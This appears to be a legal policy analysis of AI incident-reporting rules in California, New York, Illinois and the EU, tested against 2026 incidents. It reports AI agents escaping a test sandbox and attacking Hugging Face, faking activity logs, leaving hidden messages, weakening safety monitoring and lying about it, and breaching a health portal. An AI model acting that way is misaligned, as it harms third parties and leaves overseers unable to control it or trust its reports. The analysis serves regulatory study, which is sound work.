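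Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second standard depends on the facts the developer has learned, so it should apply even if no one at the company has concluded that an incident occurred. Putting off a formal finding would therefore not extend the deadline.

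This change in the standard of knowledge can matter more than the shorter deadline. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, and a later cyberattack injures a hospital patient. On day 1, the developer learns facts that make it reasonable to believe the attackers used the stolen model. Its investigators confirm this on day 19. New York's deadline would fall on day 4. If "discovering" an incident under California's law means confirming it, California's deadline would fall on day 34. Of the 30-day difference, 12 days come from New York's shorter deadline and 18 from its earlier start date.

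SB 53 does not define "discovering", however. Route Fifty describes the law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, but a regulator could argue that a developer discovers an incident once the evidence is strong. In the example, that reading would bring California's deadline forward to day 16.

New York's law is also ambiguous about when the 72-hour reporting period starts. It joins two starting points with "or" and omits "whichever is earlier", which would have settled the question. A developer could claim that it complied by reporting within 72 hours of its formal determination, even if it had good reason to believe weeks earlier that an incident had occurred. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the reasonable-belief standard almost pointless.

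The remaining differences are mostly administrative. Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The public can also report to the office, and developers have the same 24-hour reporting duty in emergencies as in California. From 2028, the office's annual report must include any changes the office recommends to the law, which could include changes to the definition of an incident. Large developers face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The same section preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

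Illinois's law follows New York's on timing and California's on definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four kinds of incident and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The 72 hours cannot start from a formal determination instead, which removes the ambiguity in New York's version.

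The Illinois law requires developers to report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. It includes the 24-hour rule, lets the public submit reports and sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

The law's main innovation is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the audit covers the company's procedures for finding them. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, which the auditors do not have to examine.

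A federal rule could eventually replace these separate reports. Under all three laws, state agencies can designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers could then comply by meeting those instead. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

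### The EU's broader list of harms

The EU's AI Act starts from the outcome. As LawAI quotes it, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by whether an incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
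- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the EU, a single death is enough for a serious incident, and the definition does not require any particular conduct by the model. The case of the customer who went to hospital after doubling her dose could qualify if the harm to her health was serious and the model's advice led to it, directly or indirectly. Her case would fall far short of the thresholds in the American laws. The EU definition's item on fundamental rights does not contain the word "serious", although the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would limit it to large-scale interference.

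Article 55(1)(c) applies this definition to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must also report possible corrective measures, which SB 53 does not require. The only deadline in the text on SpringLex (2024) is "without undue delay".

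The two articles fit together poorly because Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI *systems*, which the Act treats as products with a model inside them. LawAI explains that the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and that legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT's release without adapting the definition. The wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* suits models better, describing the duty as arising if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". However, a recital explains a law's purpose but does not create duties, and this one uses "causes" where the definition uses "directly or indirectly leads to".

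The difference between EU and California law matters most for cyberattacks. LawAI says that "property" in the EU rules, at least for AI systems, seems to mean physical objects. If so, an attack that steals data or takes over servers may not count as serious harm to property. It would then be a serious incident only if it hit critical infrastructure or infringed fundamental rights. California counts intangible property but requires $1 billion of damage, much more than the EU does.

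The European Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) say that serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure.

LawAI finds this persuasive because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed about systemic risks, and EU courts consider a law's purpose. It also notes that the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. A developer could still argue that the Commission has added a fifth item to a list of four. But only the Commission enforces these rules, so most developers have good reason to follow its interpretation.

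### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into specific numbers of days. It is voluntary, but the AI Act allows developers to rely on it to show that they comply. By spring 2026, 29 organisations had signed it, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, an issue of a newsletter on the AI Act. Measure 9.3 sets the following deadlines for an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances:

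- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

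The five-day category is the important addition because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the Code might have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days. The developer would not have to report it to Cal OES unless an injury followed.

Neither the Code nor the guidelines define how serious a breach must be. It is also not quite certain that the category includes attacks *by* a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI argues that it does, because a model that copies out its own weights is already acting as the attacker, and because the Code elsewhere lists cyberattacks by models as a systemic risk. OpenAI reported one such attack to the AI Office in 2026.

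The Code requires fairly little certainty before a developer must report. A deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and the developer need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the harm. New York and Illinois also accept reasonable belief, but the developer must have reason to believe that the incident meets every part of a much narrower definition.

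Signatories also commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to telling the companies and people who use their models how to report problems. The American laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but let them choose the method.

After the initial report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, whereas California requires only a short statement. Signatories may combine several similar incidents from the same reporting period in one report, so the Code partly adopts the idea of grouping related cases.

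The American laws expressly cover models that a developer uses only internally, while the AI Act generally applies to models placed on the EU market. LawAI considers it uncertain how far the EU duty applies to models that are still in development or that only the developer's own staff use. Recital 115 mentions development, which supports a wider reading, but neither the recital nor the Code settles the question.

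### A template, but little guidance on what counts

The European Commission released an official form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the information required by the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The form helps developers that have already decided to report but does little to help others determine whether they have to.

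More detailed guidance exists only in the European Commission's draft on high-risk systems, which does not cover general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission was consulting on the draft before finalising it. In spring 2026, the AI Office's plans still listed guidance on serious incidents as due that year. LawAI's article, published after the summer 2026 incidents, still calls for an authoritative definition of a serious cybersecurity breach and a clear answer on near misses.

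The delays in the EU's timetable mostly concern high-risk systems. The Commission missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and the proposed Digital Omnibus would postpone many of the rules for them to December 2027 and others to August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but the duty to report is already enforceable for newer models, although its scope remains unsettled. Developers that have not signed the Code must work out for themselves how to meet this duty, and the Commission expects them to explain in a report how they intend to comply with the Act.

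From January 2027, one event could trigger several deadlines. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control, permanently damages a water utility's systems and injures a worker. A developer that had signed the Code would have two days to report to the AI Office, 72 hours for New York and Illinois, and 15 days for California. If the danger to life continued, the state laws would also require it to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the worker were unhurt and the damage came to $300 million, the two-day European deadline would still apply, but the developer would probably not have to report to the three states.

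| Law | Trigger | Severity threshold | Standard of knowledge | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Stolen or altered weights and loss of control: one death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion. Deception: no harm, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority such as the police |
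| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | New office in the Department of Financial Services; same for the 24-hour duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; same for the 24-hour duty |
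| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Not specified | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Same as the AI Act, plus "serious" for cybersecurity breaches | Awareness of the model's involvement, with a causal link established or reasonably suspected | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as the AI Act |

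## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 meet the legal definitions?

The first big test of these definitions came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, but OpenAI did notify EU authorities. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under laws much older than SB 53.

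### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. To measure how well its models could hack, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI named one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as "an even more capable pre-release model".

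OpenAI did not tell the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, OpenAI said the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

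OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, and the state's allegations are mainly about the company's conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief" and still has to prove them. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

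News reports disagree about the size of the attack. The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), an automated comparison of 14 news reports, found counts from two to about 700 agents and durations from two to seven days. The agent counts probably differ because some outlets counted models and others counted running copies of them. The complaint describes hundreds of agents and an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days.

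### Three kinds of incident that need an injury or a catastrophe

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

The attack injured nobody, so it could not count as unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not the agents had reached any.

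The second kind, harm from a catastrophic risk, fits the agents' conduct well. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either would satisfy the part of the definition that covers a model's behavior. But the harm was far below the law's thresholds. The attack caused "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

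SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The escape of OpenAI's agents did not meet that definition because it killed or injured no one, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of them in the ordinary sense of the words.

Legislators chose this limit knowingly. A late amendment narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

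### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining kind of incident, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. To qualify, the agents would have had to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. They would also have had to do this outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

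In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about all of these conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public reporting at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The faked activity logs in METR's findings seem to meet the condition on deception, and probably the one on subverting monitoring as well. An agent that fakes its log misleads whoever relies on the log, which in an internal test is the developer. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents may leave notes where people don't look without meaning to hide them.

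The exception for evaluations should not have excluded the attack either. It applies only to the deception category of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and, as far as anyone has reported, not to find out whether agents would falsify their logs. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" is therefore too broad.

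Another case that KQED describes is closer to what the exception seems to be for. In April, a researcher asked Anthropic's Mythos, then still an early version, to escape from a closed-off system and send word once it was out. The model managed this and then also worked out a route to the wider internet. The breakout was the behaviour that the researcher had set out to elicit, but the extra step was not. (Neither would count as deception unless the model also misled Anthropic.)

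The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable reply is that SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and the July attack showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate one while misleading the company meant to be watching them. A developer that can't trust its logs will be slower to stop the next attack. Someone would still have to argue that this makes 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, and the law gives no baseline for that comparison.

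The attack was therefore arguably reportable under SB 53, and the argument is stronger now than in July. Snow gave his view about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the faked logs.

The delay also affects when a report would have been due. A 15-day deadline counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have fallen on 5 August, before the outside researchers had reported anything. If the faked logs made the attack reportable, the 15 days arguably began when OpenAI learned about them, and that date is not public.

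Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is difficult to judge from outside because a company that has sent no reports may have had no reportable incidents, read the law narrowly, or not looked for incidents.

The laws in New York and Illinois would not have made the answer much clearer if they had been in force. Their lower standard of knowledge helps mainly when a developer is unsure of the facts. Most of the relevant facts eventually came out, and the remaining doubt is about what the legal definitions mean.

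The state would have learned little from a report, because OpenAI's public account already covered most of what SB 53 asks for. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

### Why OpenAI notified the EU

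OpenAI notified EU authorities about the same attack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The most likely reason is that OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

OpenAI would have had a weaker reason to report under the text of the AI Act. Nobody died or fell ill, the attack did not physically damage any property, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The best argument from the Act's list would be an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, which could include data protection, but that would depend on whether the agents took personal data. According to KQED, it was still unclear in July whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging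 Face's customers or partners.

In an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, LawAI concludes that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty to report cyberattacks rests largely on the Commission's guidelines and the Code, so a developer that has not signed the Code could dispute that it had to report an identical incident. A signatory could argue that a smaller break-in was not "serious". It is also unclear what either developer would have to report if the target blocked the agents before they got in.

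It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The July attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the pre-release model. If a later attack involved only models that no customer had used, the developer would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

EU law did more to get the attack reported than to establish what had gone wrong. GovAI notes that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

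### More than 80 incidents

The Attorney General's complaint also says that the attack was one of many, and that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The news outlet NOTUS, as cited by The Stochastic Parrot, compared this with 27 cases that OpenAI had made public. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number in OpenAI's public log at 28.

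The small difference may only be due to the log growing quickly. OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), counted 19 published cases by 16 October.

If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its incidents. The figures may not be comparable, because the public cases concern misaligned behaviour in general, and some may not have involved a loss of control. Neither figure measures how serious the incidents were. An agent's brief visit to a website it should not have reached and the whole attack on Hugging Face could each count as one incident.

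The state's complaint alleges other serious incidents, including attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It also alleges that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. As described, these incidents would be reportable under SB 53 only if they injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved deceiving the developer.

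The state learned of the larger figure through an investigation. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and that, according to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". Bonta says the company's response to his subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

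OpenAI rejects this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which a spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The spokesperson said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further cases, and added that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major AI lab had identified.

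Some evidence suggests that other companies had the same problem. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own data after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar incidents. Mission Local reports that models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. It also mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* likewise reports that neither OpenAI's July attack nor the Anthropic and Meta breakouts triggered the law. But incidents at other companies do not answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information about its own.

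Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint's title page cites both laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition claim is, broadly, that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, including the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. The public nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, since any computer connected to the internet could be a target. Neither claim requires the state to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident, so a win for Bonta would not necessarily clarify what developers must report.

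The state wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, repayment of money and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted each customer who had read a misleading statement as a separate violation. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a single failure to report is $1 million.

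### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This may be one of the attacks on foreign health databases that the California complaint mentions without naming any country.

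The breach was not reportable under SB 53 on these facts. The target was more sensitive than Hugging Face, but whether an incident is reportable under SB 53 does not depend on how sensitive the data is. If the agent injured nobody and did not deceive OpenAI, only damage above $1 billion could have made the breach reportable.

The EU result is less certain. The Act's item on fundamental rights concerns obligations under EU law, which probably would not cover Australian patients' records. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is more likely to apply, since it does not depend on whose data was involved or, apparently, on where the breach took place. OpenAI would have to decide whether the breach was serious. It involved unauthorised entry into a government health system, which suggests that it was, but the prime minister described the effects as minor.

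A report to either authority would not necessarily have reached Australia. SB 53 has no general duty to warn the victim of an incident. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU, but Arnold and Llerena explain that this requires a confidentiality agreement with the country. A wider definition alone would therefore not be enough to prevent delays like Australia's three-month wait for information.

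### The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

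These cases are closer to the conduct described in SB 53's deception provision than the Hugging Face attack was. The monitoring belonged to the developer, and the agents were following routine instructions, so the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. The provision still applies differently to the two agents.

An agent can weaken monitoring without deceiving anyone. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow system, and the agent switches off a safety monitor and records the change in its log. The developer has lost some of its ability to supervise the agent, but SB 53 does not require a report because the agent used no "deceptive techniques". Based on the public account, the agent that did not lie seems to be in the same position.

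The agent that lied is a harder case because it weakened the monitoring first and denied doing so afterwards. SB 53's deception provision applies only if the model used deception *to* subvert controls or monitoring, so a developer could argue that the lie came too late to count. The better reading is probably that a false denial also subverts monitoring if it delays the repair. That would depend on whether anyone at OpenAI believed the agent, and for how long.

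It is also unclear whether the denial was deception, because a model can make a false statement about its own actions when it has lost track of them. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's "intentions", and OpenAI's remark about benign over-persistence shows how a developer might use that uncertainty. Still, the law refers to deceptive *techniques*, and a regulator could reasonably judge those by what the agent did and what it led people to believe.

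Even if the agent did deceive OpenAI, the incident might not meet the condition on catastrophic risk. The risk hardly changed if the monitor was one of several and staff restored it within minutes, but it could have increased materially if the monitor was the main safeguard on an agent capable of serious cyberattacks. Whether the incident met the definition is therefore arguable, and OpenAI holds most of the information needed to decide.

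Neither case has an obvious harm to report under the AI Act. The Code might apply if weakening the monitoring counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. That would be a strained reading, because the agents appear to have used access that OpenAI had already given them. The complaint's separate allegation about administrator-level access to critical systems would fit the Code's wording much better.

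### The visa forms

In another case, an Anthropic model submitted visa forms to a live government website. This is a useful test of the legal definitions because filling in a public form doesn't involve a break-in and usually causes no damage. Any harm would come from officials processing an application that no applicant meant to make.

SB 53 would not require a report. Submitting the forms does not appear to have caused death, injury or catastrophic loss. If the forms contained false information, the model may have deceived the government, but the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer".

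The EU rules probably would not require a report either. The forms were open to the public, so submitting them is hard to describe as a cybersecurity breach. The answer could change if the forms contained a real person's details. An unwanted application might then infringe data protection rules or damage that person's chances of getting a visa, and Anthropic would have to consider the AI Act's item on fundamental rights. A rule based on whether an agent had exceeded its authority would be easier to apply here, because the main question would be whether anyone had permitted the model to submit the forms.

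The table applies the laws to the publicly known facts of each event. New York and Illinois use the definitions in California's SB 53, so from January 2027 the answers under their laws would generally be the same.

| Event | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | **Arguable.** The faked logs may be "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", but it is disputable whether they show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | **Arguable.** Depends on whether data theft infringed obligations protecting "fundamental rights" | **Reportable.** A "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks |
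| Medicare portal breach | **Not reportable.** No "death or bodily injury" and no known deception of the developer | **Not reportable.** The rights obligations must arise under EU law, and no other listed harm is known | **Arguable.** Depends on whether the breach was "serious" |
| Weakened monitoring, with a false denial | **Arguable.** Depends on whether the agent used deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring", and on "materially increased catastrophic risk" | **Not reportable.** The event must lead to a listed harm | **Arguable, but weak.** Depends on whether misuse of existing access is a "cybersecurity breach" |
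| Weakened monitoring, without a lie | **Not reportable.** No "deceptive techniques" | **Not reportable.** The event must lead to a listed harm | **Arguable, but weak.** Same question about a "cybersecurity breach" |
| Visa forms | **Not reportable.** Any deception was not "against the frontier developer" | **Not reportable**, unless the forms affected a real person's "fundamental rights" | **Not reportable**, with the same exception; using a public form is not a "cybersecurity breach" |

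## When is harm attributed to the model, the deployer or the user?

OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it also built the test environment and set the task, so there was little doubt that the incident was OpenAI's. Most cases will involve more parties. A clinic might build an assistant on another company's model, write its own instructions for it and let patients type in their symptoms. If the assistant gives bad advice and a patient dies, three questions need separate answers: whether the model contributed to the death, who was at fault and who has to tell the government.

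### Involvement, fault and the duty to report

A company can have a duty to report a death that was not its fault. The US drug rule covers deliberate overdoses, even if the company made and labelled the drug correctly. By contrast, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train frontier models, so the clinic would have no duty to report under them even if a court found that it wrote its instructions negligently.

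Fault usually takes the longest to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes harm. Existing liability doctrine makes it hard to prove how much each contributed. The paper suggests borrowing rules from other fields, such as pollution law, which makes each contributor liable for its share of the cleanup unless it can show otherwise. Another option is to presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company rebut this. Such rules help a court decide who pays, perhaps years later, but a government that wants a report within 10 or 15 days of a death cannot wait for that decision.

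How much people blame one party, or see it as the cause of harm, also depends on which other parties are involved. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm even though it was far removed from it. This reduced the causal responsibility they assigned to the user, but not to the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, found that blame first placed on an AI system tended to shift to the victim or the user.

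The mock jurors also blamed the AI system more often when its deployer had contributed to the harm. They gave it some of the fault in 39.6% of responses about a leaked manuscript and 37.1% about lost data, compared with 15.6% about a fake kidnapping and 9.5% about a weight-loss plan, both cases in which the deployer had not contributed. The cases differed in other ways too, so the deployer's role may not explain the whole gap.

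The participants were members of the public judging short stories. A company's safety staff would have more information, but also more reason to blame someone else. If the duty to report depended on fault, each company in the chain could conclude in good faith that another was at fault and had to report the event.

Companies' reports to investors suggest that a reporting system tied to liability might miss harms to society at large. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in US securities filings. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of incidents that damaged things like democratic processes or the information people rely on. According to the paper, this is because no single victim of these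 wider harms can hold the company to account. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so the companies were not necessarily breaking any rule.

### How close a link each rule requires

The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems uses a "but-for" test. Under this test, an incident or malfunction caused the harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The guidance also accepts probable causes, but it gives two standards of probability in the same parenthesis, "reasonably likely" and "more probable".

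Requiring that the model probably caused the harm can give a different answer from requiring only that it is reasonably likely to have done so. Suppose a patient dies of a heart attack after an assistant tells him to wait for a routine appointment, and a cardiologist estimates that immediate treatment would have given him a 40% chance of survival. The bad advice probably didn't make the difference between life and death, but it is reasonably likely that it did. The answer could also depend on whether the harm is considered "in its concrete form", which here means his death at home that night. If he had gone to hospital, he would probably not have died that way, even if he had died in hospital two days later.

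An AI system can still indirectly cause harm when a human decision comes between its output and the harm. All the guidance's examples of indirect causation include such a decision, as when a doctor misses a condition because an AI system wrongly classified the patient as low risk. The guidance's exclusion for users' mistakes applies only if the use was both wrong and unexpected. If a parent describes a toddler's symptoms to a clinic's assistant meant for adults, the clinic could hardly claim that the use was unexpected, even if it was wrong.

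The US rule for medical devices, Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, has a looser test and no such exclusion. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if it has information reasonably suggesting that its device "may have caused or contributed to" it. The definition expressly includes events that result from user error. This is sensible because a mistake that nurses make at 40 hospitals probably means that the device is confusing, even if any one of them may have been careless. A manufacturer need not report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement would reasonably conclude that the device played no part, but it must report if the evidence is unclear.

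The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also accepts a suspected cause, but it does not specify how likely a "reasonable likelihood" is. It presumably does not require a developer to be more than 50% sure, since that would mean establishing a cause rather than suspecting one. The Code does not exclude harm from unexpected use.

California's SB 53 is stricter about stolen weights and loss of control, which are reportable only if they cause a death or injury. In AGORA's copy of the law, the looser phrase "materially contribute" appears only in the definition of catastrophic risk, and "materially" is not defined. Much of the help models give falls between solving the hardest step in making a weapon, which would surely be a material contribution, and correcting the spelling in the plans, which would not.

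Two of SB 53's exclusions also concern causation. The exclusion for publicly available information would cover a model that recites a page from a textbook. It is less likely to cover a model that picks out the right page, notices the user's mistakes and answers follow-up questions, because a textbook can't do those things. The information must also be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on the exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answer.

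The exclusion for models combined with other software adds little, since the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution. But it implies that a developer is not excused just because someone else built the product around its model.

### Why drug regulators collect suspicions

The US drug rule requires even less of a causal link than the device rule, because it applies whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible. A company can judge whether the drug caused the event before sending a 15-day report mainly when the case comes from a formal study, which provides better evidence.

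A doctor with one patient usually can't tell whether a drug caused a symptom, and if every doctor waits to be sure before reporting, the pattern will be missed. The same would be true of AI. Suppose 200 clinics use the same assistant and each has one death in which there is a 30% chance that bad advice made the difference. If clinics had to report only deaths that the advice probably caused, none would report, though we would expect it to have made the difference in about 60 of them. If suspicion were enough, the agency would get 200 reports. It couldn't tell which deaths were due to the advice, but it might notice that many of the patients had described the same symptom, and it could compare death rates with those at similar clinics that don't use the assistant.

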